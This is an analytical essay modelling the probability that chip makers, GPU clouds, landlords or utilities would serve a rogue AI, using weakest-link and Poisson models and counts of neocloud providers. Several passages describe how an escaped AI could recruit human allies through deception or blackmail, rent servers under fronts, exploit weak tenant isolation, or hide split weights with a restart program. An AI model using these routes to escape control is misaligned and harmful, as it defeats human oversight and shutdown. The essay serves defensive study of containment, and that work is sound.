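# How likely is it that at least one supplier would serve a rogue AI? Building and judging the probability model

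## Why one willing supplier might be enough

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can run only where somebody provides chips, a data centre, electricity and repairs, all of which people control today. A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and has escaped their control. A *supplier* is any organisation that can decide for itself whether to provide chips, computing, hosting or electricity. Suppliers could try to stop a rogue AI by refusing to serve it. Those that ought to refuse form a *withholding coalition*, and a *defector* is a supplier that serves the rogue AI anyway, whether by choice, under pressure or without knowing who the customer is.

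People often cite a rogue AI's dependence on suppliers as a reason not to worry, because suppliers could refuse to serve it. How reliable that refusal would be depends on how likely each supplier is to defect, whether suppliers tend to defect together, and how much a single defector can deliver.

### Dependence as reassurance

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, argues that an AI that killed everybody would also doom itself. People run the power plants it depends on, and the grid's parts keep breaking. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains, which has only a few key firms at each step and relies heavily on knowledge that engineers learned on the job.

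The AI might learn to do all this by itself, but it could be confident of success only after trying. AI Impacts points out that people would notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacturing much sooner than they would notice a hidden intention. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, which give it a reason to survive. An AI without such goals might destroy its own support, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

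Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, reaches a related conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team listed four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity: the objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on once nobody was left to support it. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Two of them concern human help, which the AI would need at first and later have to do without.

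Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on people, which she calls *self-sufficient AI*. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The systems would need robots to maintain the grid and the buildings just to keep running, and to grow they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. According to a later post in the newsletter, taking away the people would still cut output by 100 per cent in every major sector of the economy.

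Forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient differ by decades. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent.

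Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars work well in trials and then spread slowly because they cost too much to run and repair, and he doubts that robots will soon match the human hand or its ability to heal. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. She expects AI systems to learn new physical tasks quickly and sees large profits for whoever automates chip production. Neither forecast is based on a measured trend in self-sufficiency, because nobody has yet mapped which jobs in AI production still need a person. On either view AI depends on people now, and on Lee's it could do so for most of a lifetime.

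### Some help is easier to get than everyone's

The reassurance applies to an AI that removes all people, but much less to one that leaves the economy running and finds a few people to work with. Cotra concedes in *Planned Obsolescence* that an AI might manipulate or coerce some people into building the infrastructure it needs, perhaps in secret, and might even take control of the world while still depending on human labour. *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's analysis of how AI could transform physical production, likewise describes a first stage in which AI directs human labour, before fully robotic factories.

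Holden Karnofsky develops the objection in most detail in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes for the sake of argument that many AI systems of roughly human ability coordinate against humanity. He argues that, because people could unplug their servers, the AIs would look for servers nobody would unplug. They could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, and might look to outsiders like a group of people running a trading business. The AIs could also stay on a company's own machines and fake the signs of ordinary work. Karnofsky thinks that a "relatively modest amount of property safe from shutdown" could house a large population of AIs, which would then earn money, recruit more allies and expand.

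He rightly calls this part of the essay speculative. Much of the argument depends on the word "modest", which he does not quantify. But the scenario needs no new technology on the supply side, only a landlord and a hosting company that do not ask too many questions.

In reply to the idea that an AI might persuade or enslave the people it needs, AI Impacts argues that it would have to win over all the relevant people across the world, which is far harder than winning over a small, chosen group. This argument is good if the AI has to take command of a whole supply chain, but weak if the AI can rent computers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, and Lee agrees with the order of magnitude. Their work already supports everyone who uses a computer. A rogue AI with one hosting contract would rely on the miners, chip engineers and grid operators behind that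 contract, none of whom would have to know about it or consent to it.

The number of people whose labour an AI needs is therefore a poor guide to how many must defect. Cotra says that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" will matter a great deal for AI takeover scenarios. For an AI that is content to live among people, a few defectors could matter well before that. The chip lifetime of five to seven years also supports this. A rogue AI in a working data centre would need electricity constantly, but it could go for years without new chips.

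A bargaining model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, helps to show what a defector changes. Mohseni examines the hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. In the model the two sides divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human support, so that θ = 0 means full dependence and θ = 1 full independence. Let x̄ be the share of resources that keeps human labour and infrastructure going, and x_h the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI cares nothing for people, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

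θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If the larger of the two shares were, hypothetically, 0.3, such a division would exist until θ reached 0.7. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that θ rises as AI grows more capable.

Most of the paper's results treat humanity as a single party that either supplies the AI or does not, but real suppliers decide separately. The leverage of those that refuse depends on how productive the AI remains without them, and a supplier that keeps serving the AI raises that productivity just as a better robot would. Humanity as a whole could therefore be indispensable to an AI even if no particular group of refusing suppliers had any leverage over it.

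### Refusal as a weakest-link effort

Economists have a name for joint efforts of this kind. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied how individual contributions combine to produce public goods, benefits that a whole community shares. The usual assumption is that they add up. Under the *weakest-link* rule, however, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, so any member can limit what everyone gets, just as one weak link limits the strength of a chain. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts.

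Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same three rules to the reliability of systems, using city walls as an example. A city's safety may depend on the total work that goes into its wall, on the wall's height at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one. A withholding coalition resembles the wall with a low point. Its members contribute by checking their customers, turning down money and resisting threats. But a rogue AI that needs only one host can try them all, so if one host in twenty is careless, the care taken by the other nineteen doesn't make up for it.

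Varian also shows what happens as the group grows. Let P(x) be the probability that the system holds when the least diligent member makes effort x, with each further unit of effort adding less than the one before. Every member values success equally, at 1, and member *i* pays a cost c_i per unit of effort. If members look after their own interests, the best outcome they can sustain satisfies

P′(x) = max c_i.

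The left side is the extra reliability that one more unit of effort adds. The member with the highest costs stops first, and the others gain nothing by going further, because the lowest effort determines the group's reliability. Adding a member can raise the group's highest cost but never lower it, so in this model reliability tends to fall as a group with varied costs grows. If all members are identical, the group's size doesn't affect its reliability.

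Differences between suppliers are easy to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its chips, notes that cloud companies can already suspend accounts and restrict access to chips. The main limitation it identifies is that customers can move to providers in less regulated jurisdictions or use computers on their own premises, which this method can't reach. A rogue AI with a plausible human front would have the same options. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures that would raise the low points of the wall in Varian's image, including strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, as well as publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AI.

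Weakest-link efforts do not always fail. Hirshleifer found that communities undersupply a public good less severely under this rule than under the ordinary adding-up rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least under it, because nobody can count on the others to cover a shortfall. Hirshleifer used the idea to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, and an escaped AI might well count as a disaster. This is a reason not to assume that suppliers would be casual, but it applies to members who know what is at stake and are tempted to leave the work to others. A host fooled by a false identity is not free-riding, and a host under blackmail faces a different choice from anybody in those experiments.

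The weakest-link rule also describes a group's refusal only if one member could supply enough computing for a rogue AI. If the AI needed more than any one defector could provide, Varian's total-effort case would fit better, and a small defector would hardly matter.

### Three suppliers

The risk depends on the number of suppliers and the links between them. Suppose each of three hosting companies has a 10 per cent chance of defecting within a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

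Suppose first that the companies are *independent*, which means that learning whether one defects would not change our 10 per cent estimate for any of the others. The chance that all three refuse is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of at least one defector is 27.1 per cent. With one company it would be 10 per cent, and with two 19 per cent. Each supplier adds risk here, even though all three are alike, because each gives the rogue AI another chance to find a willing one.

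Companies may instead be *correlated*. With positive correlation, they tend to defect together. All three might use the same software to check identities, for instance, so a forgery that gets past one would get past them all. Correlation is negative when one company's defection makes the others less likely to defect, as might happen if a rogue AI stopped looking once it had found a host. The table compares independence with the two extremes of correlation, keeping each company's own chance of defecting at 10 per cent.

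| Outcome | Independent | Always together | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defector | 72.9% | 90% | 70% |
| Exactly one | 24.3% | 0% | 30% |
| Exactly two | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% | 0% |
| **At least one** | **27.1%** | **10%** | **30%** |
| **At least two** | **2.8%** | **10%** | **0%** |

The average number of defectors is 0.3 in every column. Correlation changes only how likely companies are to defect together. If one defector is enough to defeat the refusal, the risk is lowest of the three cases when companies always act alike, at 10 per cent compared with 27.1 per cent under independence. If it takes two, the risk is highest when companies always act alike, at more than three times the risk under independence.

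The risk depends on both how likely it is that at least one supplier defects and whether a single defector can supply enough. The likelihood is hard to interpret on its own, because whether one defector is enough determines even whether correlation between suppliers raises or lowers the risk.

Other fields have long worked on problems of the same form. Reliability engineers calculate the chance that a system fails from the chances that its parts do, lenders estimate how many borrowers will default at once, and game theorists study choices that depend on what others choose. But there appears to be no published estimate of the chance that a chip maker, a hosting company or an electricity utility would serve a rogue AI. These methods can therefore show how the overall risk changes with an assumed probability, but they cannot provide that probability.

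## Define defection and count the suppliers

A probability of 10 per cent means little until the event is defined. The three hosting companies in the example might serve a rogue AI by knowingly signing a contract with it, by leaving a free trial account running for a weekend, or by failing to notice that it had broken in. If one person puts *p*, the chance that a given supplier defects, at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, they may have different events in mind.

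### What counts as a defection

In the running example, a hosting company defects if its computers run the rogue AI at any time during the year after the authorities ask hosts to refuse it. The example counts companies rather than data centers because companies decide whether to refuse. A signed contract or a deposit doesn't count unless the company also runs the AI. The customer may be the AI itself or a person or firm that rents on its behalf. Otherwise, no defection would count if the AI rented everything through one human ally. The example sets no minimum amount of computing, since the amount affects whether a defection does any damage but not whether it happens.

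The length of the period changes the probability considerably. If the yearly chance stayed at 10 per cent and each year were independent of the last, the chance over five years would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The year starts only when there is a rogue AI to refuse, so p is a conditional probability. A host with a p of 10 per cent has a one-in-ten chance of taking in a rogue AI in a year when one is seeking a host, which doesn't mean it will take one in about once a decade. The overall chance is the conditional probability multiplied by the chance that such a year comes.

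A rogue AI gets the same computing whether it deceives a host or persuades it, but the likelihood of defection depends heavily on what the host knows and whether it agreed to anything. An estimate of p should therefore treat four kinds of defector separately.

### Willing, coerced, unwitting and compromised suppliers

A *willing* supplier knows whom it serves and chooses to do so, perhaps for money or because it expects the AI to win. Its p depends on its motives and the penalties it faces, and a company close to bankruptcy has less to lose than most. The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 80 per cent of independent *neoclouds*, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, will have to close by the end of the decade. For now, though, the market is strong. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*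 reports that the yearly rental price of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rose from about $1.95 to $2.65 an hour between May 2025 and May 2026. A host with plenty of ordinary customers has little reason to take a dangerous one, so the chance of willing defection probably rises when the market turns down.

A *coerced* supplier also knows whom it serves but would rather refuse. The AI might blackmail a manager or threaten to destroy the company's data, or a government might order the company to provide the service. Legal penalties deter coerced suppliers less than willing ones, since the company faces something worse if it refuses.

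An *unwitting* supplier believes that its customer is an ordinary business. Its p depends on how well it checks its customers, and hardly at all on its loyalty. A host whose managers intend to refuse every rogue AI can still have a high p if anyone with a credit card can open an account.

A supplier is *compromised* if the AI hacks into its machines, or into a real customer's account, without the supplier having agreed to serve it. AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, as METR described that August in its investigation of one such break-in. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reproduces a September post in which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned that rogue agents would next try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

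Tests of the hosts give some support to his warning. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports tests of GPU clouds for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates them. Two hosts, FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam and Ori in London and Dallas, had misconfigured the keys that separate customers on the internal network, and on FPT's system the testers could see every other customer's connections. An intruder would start with that view, though it would not by itself give control of other customers' machines. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* similarly reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had found only one neocloud whose safeguards between customers were strong enough to consider.

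None of this evidence gives a probability. The table uses invented figures to divide the example's 10 per cent among the four kinds of defection. The figures add up to 10 per cent because the example counts each defection as only one kind.

| Kind of defector | Knows whom it serves? | Agreed to serve? | p depends mainly on | Illustrative p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | Yes | Yes | Motives and penalties | 1% |
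| Coerced | Yes | Under threat | Exposure to threats | 1% |
| Unwitting | No | Yes, but to a false customer | Identity checks | 5% |
| Compromised | No | No | Computer security | 3% |
| **Any kind** | | | | **10%** |

A model that counted only deliberate betrayal would use the 1 per cent in the top row. With three independent hosts, the chance of at least one defector would then be 3 per cent instead of 27.1. The true split could be quite different, but there is reason to expect the lower rows to be larger, because they require only a mistake, whereas willing defection requires a company to accept a known danger. Mistakes may matter less once they happen, however, because a host that discovers the truth will normally cut the AI off, while a willing host will try to hide it.

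### What hosts have to check

The main American rule on cloud customers' identities is directly relevant to unwitting defection, but it still appears to be a proposal. An executive order in January 2021 directed the Department of Commerce to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreigners who open accounts. A second order, in October 2023, extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The department published its proposed rule in January 2024. Providers would have to keep a written customer identification programme, which National Law Review compares to the information banks hold on their customers. They would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The rule's definition of a cloud service would include free trials, according to Cozen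 O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024).

The legal database AGORA, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In a more recent post, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, also treats the rule as unfinished and expects providers to get a year to comply once it is final. According to the post, the Department of Commerce had by January 2026 written identity checks into its export licences for advanced AI chips. If so, some hosts outside the United States may have to check their customers to get chips, even though the general rule for American clouds is not in force. However, VOVE ID has an interest in making such duties sound urgent, and the licence conditions would not reach hosts that already own enough chips.

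The proposed rule would have obvious gaps even if it took effect. Its identity requirement applies to foreign customers, so a rogue AI could avoid it by using an American front. Its reporting duty applies to training, so it would not cover an escaped AI that only ran copies of itself. An identity check also can't catch a human ally who rents servers under a real name, as in Karnofsky's scenario. The check would help most against invented people and stolen identities.

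Commercial pressure doesn't obviously lead hosts to verify their customers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reprints a list of rating criteria that SemiAnalysis sent to hosts in August 2025. The list covers audits, network security and much else, and it rewards hosts that make signing up easy, but it has no item on whether a host verifies its customers' identities.

### How many hosts there are

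SemiAnalysis also regularly counts GPU clouds. It tracked 124 providers in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 in November 2025. By September 2026, Nanos and colleagues put the number at 323. The total grew by 160 per cent in under two years, though part of the rise may come from more thorough searching. The totals are also uncertain. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* (2025) gave 131 companies for the March 2025 edition, while SemiAnalysis gives 169.

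Most of these hosts are small. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis rated 84 providers and advertised that its ratings covered 95 per cent of the market by volume, which suggests that the other 125 shared the remaining 5 per cent. Small hosts greatly affect the chance that at least one supplier defects, but they have much less effect on how much computing a defector can deliver.

A broader directory, viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), listed 588 operators in July 2026, including general-purpose clouds that rent out GPUs among many other things. It classifies 375 as direct operators, which run their own hardware, and another 76 as resellers and 32 as marketplaces, both of which sell access to other companies' machines. The other 105 are unclassified.

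Yet viabandwidth also states that 431 of its operators use capacity run by others, which cannot be true if 375 run their own. It reached 431 by subtracting the 157 operators that run their own internet address space from its total of 588. A company can own its chips and use another company's network addresses, so the 431 are not all resellers. The directory also has plain errors, such as a profile that classifies SemiAnalysis as a direct operator and gives the title of one of its reviews as the operating company.

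ABI Research's *The State of Neocloud* (2025) gives a similar number, 558, but it counts the data centres that neoclouds operated in 2025. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has 49 of them, so using this count would treat its single decision about whether to serve a rogue AI as 49 decisions.

How to count a reseller depends on the definition of the event. If a reseller passes a rogue AI on to the company that owns the machines, counting both companies would count one failure twice. Under the definition in the example, only the owner defects, because the AI runs on the owner's computers. Resellers still raise the owner's p, because each gives the AI another way in and the owner may never see the final customer's name. Counting only owners, the number of hosts in 2026 was somewhere in the low hundreds. It could be higher, because the marketplaces draw on many independent GPU owners whom neither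 count lists by name.

### Chips, buildings and power

In the other layers the numbers of companies are smaller or harder to establish. The table names the main ones.

| Layer | Suppliers | Limits of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon, Huawei, Groq, Cerebras, SambaNova, Recogni | Omits many start-ups and Chinese designers |
| Foundries, which manufacture the chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Main makers of advanced chips only |
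| Makers of high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Omits newer Chinese makers |
| Data-centre landlords | TeraWulf, Cipher Digital, Hut 8, Core Scientific, Applied Digital, Galaxy, IREN, Ionic Digital | Landlords to a few large neoclouds in the United States |
| Power companies | Varies by site | No useful world total |

Some of the ten designers' chips are more widely available than others. In the viabandwidth directory, 339 operators list Nvidia's H100 and 91 list AMD's MI300X. Some designers also operate in more than one layer. Google and Amazon design chips and rent them out, and Nvidia invests in its own customers. A model that treated the layers as separate groups of companies would count these firms twice.

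Landlords should be counted as a separate layer because many hosts own no buildings. Measured AI describes a typical arrangement in which a former bitcoin miner owns the land, grid connection and building shell, and a neocloud leases the space for 10 to 15 years and fills it with GPUs. The table lists the eight landlords it names as predominant. The full number is larger because neoclouds also rent from ordinary data-centre companies.

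Power companies should be counted by site rather than worldwide, because a host cannot switch to a distant utility without moving its machines. Often only a single grid operator can supply a given site. Some developers are reducing their dependence on the grid by generating their own power. Crusoe, a neocloud, has procured 155 gas turbines and generators with a total capacity of about 3.8 gigawatts, including a plant of more than 350 megawatts at its campus in Abilene, Texas. A host with its own gas plant could keep running after the grid operator cut it off, as long as somebody sold it gas.

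### How many decide for themselves

Hundreds of companies make fewer than hundreds of separate decisions, because one person or body can decide for several of them. The model counts two suppliers as separate deciders if no single person or body can decide for both whether to serve the rogue AI. Two suppliers may fail this test because they share an owner, jurisdiction, landlord or lender, or because they are linked by a resale agreement. Separate deciders may still be statistically dependent, for example because they use the same identity-checking software.

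Common ownership is the clearest reason to count two names as one decider. Core42, a cloud company with sites in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, is a division of G42, and Nanos and colleagues describe the data-centre company Khazna as Core42's sister company. BytePlus belongs to ByteDance, and the investment company Brookfield has bought Ori. A takeover can reduce the number of deciders even if every server stays in place. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy its landlord Core Scientific for $9 billion, and the two remain separate deciders only because Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October.

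The number of suppliers in the calculation should depend on the kind of defection. Merging subsidiaries into one supplier is right for willing and coerced defection, because the parent company can decide for all of them. Merging can be wrong when the supplier is deceived or broken into, because two subsidiaries with separate sign-up pages and separate networks give a rogue AI two systems to target, even if the same company owns both.

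Landlords and lenders have more limited power, since they can usually stop a host from serving a rogue AI but cannot force it to serve one. Measured AI describes a site in which four companies have a stake. In Ward County, Texas, the neocloud Nscale leases a former bitcoin mine from Ionic Digital and plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia chips there for Microsoft. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the rent over the first five years, and Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent. Ionic could in principle remove a rogue AI by evicting Nscale, but Nscale is its only tenant, so Ionic would lose all its rental income.

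Measured AI profiles six neoclouds that together earn most of the sector's revenue: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Fluidstack, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale. Microsoft is a large customer of all of them except Fluidstack, and accounted for about 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Google guarantees the leases at all five of Fluidstack's American sites. If Microsoft and Google both insisted that these hosts refuse a rogue AI, the six companies might act like only two decision-makers. Two is the lowest reasonable count, because the hosts depend on Microsoft and Google but are not controlled by them. Crusoe also has Oracle, Meta and Google as customers, so it could go against Microsoft's wishes more easily than CoreWeave could.

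Resale creates a similar tie. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents computing from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. A customer who signs with Microsoft may be using a machine owned by Nscale in a building owned by Ionic. Any of these three companies might be able to stop the service, but only Microsoft has checked the customer.

Sometimes the unit to count is a state, because a government can close all the hosts on its territory at once or order them to change their customers. Core42's compliance restrictions prevent anybody outside the United Arab Emirates from renting GPUs at its sites there. Government-backed projects made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, although companies appear to own most of the resulting computing. Epoch AI groups all Chinese owners together in its statistics but warns that this doesn't imply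 government ownership. Those owners would act as a single decision-maker only if the Chinese government took a position on the rogue AI and enforced it.

The operators in viabandwidth's directory have capacity in 48 countries. If each government decided whether the hosts on its territory would serve a rogue AI, the number of deciders would fall from several hundred companies to 48 states. This would make the refusal more likely to hold if all 48 enforced it. But a government that hoped to use the AI against its rivals could order its hosts to serve the AI, and then every host in the country would defect together, even if its owners wanted to refuse.

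## Calculate the chance if suppliers decide independently

Suppose each of n suppliers defects within a year with the same probability p. Each then refuses with probability 1 − p. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is the product of their separate chances, (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one defects, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For three hosts at 10 per cent each, this gives the 27.1 per cent of the first example.

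### From three hosts to 209

From here on, the running example covers the market for rented GPUs instead of three companies. It uses the 209 GPU clouds that Nanos and colleagues tracked in November 2025, which is a low figure because their count had reached 323 by September 2026. It sets p at 1 per cent a year, which is invented, as the earlier 10 per cent was. Keeping 10 per cent would have made it almost certain that at least one host would serve the AI, because the chance of all 209 refusing in a year would be less than one in three billion.

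If each supplier has a 1 per cent chance (p) of serving the rogue AI, the chance that all 209 refuse is 0.99²⁰⁹, or about 12 per cent. The chance that at least one agrees is therefore about 88 per cent. The table gives the result for other numbers of suppliers and other values of p, all illustrative.

| Suppliers | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
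| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 209 | 18.9% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| 323 | 27.6% | 96.1% | over 99.9% |

Uncertainty about the number of hosts matters less than uncertainty about p. Using the newer count of 323 raises the result from 88 to 96 per cent, but keeping the original count and lowering p from 1 to 0.1 per cent reduces it to 19 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two values of p, because no host has yet been through even one such year. At 1 per cent, a host would give way once in a hundred such years, compared with once in a thousand at 0.1 per cent.

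When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. The result then depends almost entirely on np, the average number of defectors, which is 2.09 in the example. This is why ten suppliers at 1 per cent and a hundred at 0.1 per cent give nearly the same answer in the table. Halving either the number of hosts or each host's chance of defecting would lower the 88 per cent to about 65.

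Closing a few suppliers barely lowers the risk. The first supplier adds one percentage point to it, while the 209th adds only 0.12 of a point, because at least one of the others would probably serve the AI anyway. If more than half the suppliers left the market and only 100 remained, the chance would still be 63 per cent.

The formula can also run backwards, from a tolerable total risk P to the reliability that each supplier would need:

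p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

To keep the total at 5 per cent with 209 hosts, p would have to be about 0.025 per cent a year, or one in 4,000. With only ten hosts, p could be 0.5 per cent. The stricter standard looks hard to meet, given how little most hosts have to check. When SemiAnalysis tested GPU clouds, it found two with misconfigured keys on their internal networks. If each of those two had a 2.5 per cent chance of letting a rogue AI in, the total would be almost 5 per cent even if the other 207 hosts never did.

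A coalition that met such a standard would benefit even if its suppliers did not decide independently, because the chance that at least one supplier defects can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each of 209 hosts had a 0.02 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that at least one would defect could not exceed 4.2 per cent.

### When suppliers differ

Real hosts don't share one value of p. If supplier 1 defects with probability p₁, supplier 2 with probability p₂ and so on, each contributes its own chance of refusing:

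P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The result is never lower than the largest single p, just as Varian's city wall protects no better than its lowest point. If one host has a 50 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that at least one supplier defects is 50 per cent or more, however careful the others are.

It might seem safe to replace all these figures by their average, but the average understates the risk. Take two hosts whose probabilities lie a distance d above and below the average p. The chance that both refuse is

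(1 − p − d)(1 − p + d) = (1 − p)² − d².

So for a given average p, any difference between the two suppliers makes it less likely that both refuse. Likewise, any number of suppliers are most likely to all refuse when they have the same p. This applies to known differences between suppliers. Uncertainty about a p that they all share makes it more likely that all of them refuse.

Using the average p for every host usually causes only a small error. Nanos and colleagues rated only 84 of their 209 hosts, and the rated companies may be more careful. If each of them had a p of 0.2 per cent and each of the other 125 had a p of 1.54 per cent, the average would still be 1 per cent and the total would still round to 88 per cent. Even if ten hosts had a p of 20.9 per cent and the other 199 had a p of zero, the average would again be 1 per cent and the total would be about 90 per cent.

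The value of an inspection changes much more. In the lopsided case, an authority that made the ten bad hosts reliable would remove the whole risk. If the risk were spread evenly, making any ten hosts perfect would reduce it only from 87.8 to 86.5 per cent. We can therefore ignore the differences between suppliers when estimating the total risk, with little loss of accuracy, but anyone trying to reduce the risk needs to know which suppliers are weak.

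### How long until the first defector

A yearly chance leaves open when in the year a defection happens. For that the model needs a rate. Let h be the rate at which a supplier that has not yet defected does so, and assume that it stays constant. Divide a period of t years into m equal steps. In each short step the supplier defects with a chance of about ht/m, so it gets through all of them with a chance of about (1 − ht/m)^m. As the steps become shorter, this approaches e^(−ht). Multiplying over n independent suppliers gives e^(−nht) for the chance that nobody has defected, and so

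P(at least one within t years) = 1 − e^(−nht).

With h at 0.01 a year, the 209 hosts together defect at a rate of 2.09 a year. The chance of at least one defection is 16 per cent after a month, 50 per cent after four months, 65 per cent after six months and 88 per cent after a year. After five years it is above 99.99 per cent, so refusals by hosts like these would only delay a rogue AI that could survive that long while it searched.

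A constant rate simplifies the calculation but isn't very plausible. A rogue AI could try every sign-up page in its first week, before most hosts heard the warning, so unwitting defections would cluster at the beginning. Willing defections might come later, for instance after a slump in rental prices left hosts short of customers. If h changes over time but doesn't depend on who has already defected, the formula still works with the average rate over the period. With the same average, the chance for the whole year doesn't change, but the first defection may come much sooner or later than four months.

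### Stopping defectors

So far, a host that runs the AI for one afternoon counts as much as one that runs it all year. One objection is that the authorities would intervene, and a defector that they cut off within hours might hardly matter. Accounting for this means calculating the chance that some host is serving the AI at a given moment, rather than the chance that some host defects during the year.

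This depends on the *removal time*, the time from the start of a defector's service until somebody stops it. A shop that gets 60 customers an hour, each of whom stays ten minutes, has ten people in it on average. In the same way, if defections begin at a rate of 2.09 a year and last d years on average, an average of 2.09d hosts are serving the AI at any moment. If the defections start independently and none affects how long another lasts, the number under way follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent events that occur at a steady rate. The chance that such a number is zero is e raised to minus its average, which gives

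P(at least one active) ≈ 1 − e^(−2.09d).

| Average removal time | Rate of 0.1% a year per host | Rate of 1% a year per host |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| One week | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| One month | 1.7% | 16.0% |
| Three months | 5.1% | 40.7% |
| One year | 18.9% | 87.6% |

The percentages are also the share of time that the AI would have at least one host. If removal took one month on average, that would be about eight weeks in the year. If the authorities removed defectors in nine days on average, the chance at any moment would be 5 per cent. Without removal, hosts would have to be about forty times as reliable to keep the chance over the year to 5 per cent. These two chances measure different things, but comparing them suggests that stopping defectors quickly may be easier than preventing defection.

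The approximation assumes that the process has run long enough to settle down, and that a host is as likely to defect after being stopped as it was before. In practice, a host would probably be more careful after being stopped, but the AI might learn from each attempt which approaches work.

The formula uses only the average removal time, which a few long cases can dominate. Suppose the authorities stop nine defectors in ten within a day, but the tenth hides its customer for a year. The average is then 37 days, and the chance that at least one defector is active is 19 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent if every case ended in a day. The long cases are likely to involve willing hosts, or hosts that nobody has the power to stop.

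The model also assumes that the AI survives the gaps between hosts. To do so, it needs a stored copy of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a way to start running them again. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes how a rogue AI could split its weights into pieces and hide them on many people's personal devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when reports suggest that the emergency measures are ending. He concedes that running the AI this way might be impractically slow, and the AI would first have to get access to a great many devices. But it could also return from a copy left in ordinary online storage, much as an illegal website can reopen with a new host after a takedown. Gruetzemacher therefore separates *containment*, which stops the AI from operating freely, from *threat neutralisation*,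 which makes sure that it cannot come back. He argues that if the authorities lift containment before neutralising the threat, they will face the same threat again.

### How long it takes to find the machines

There appears to be no published estimate of how long it would take to remove a host that serves a rogue AI. Someone would have to find the machines, get the authority to act, and then switch them off or disconnect them. The evidence on each step comes mainly from exercises, legal analysis and companies' plans for their own systems.

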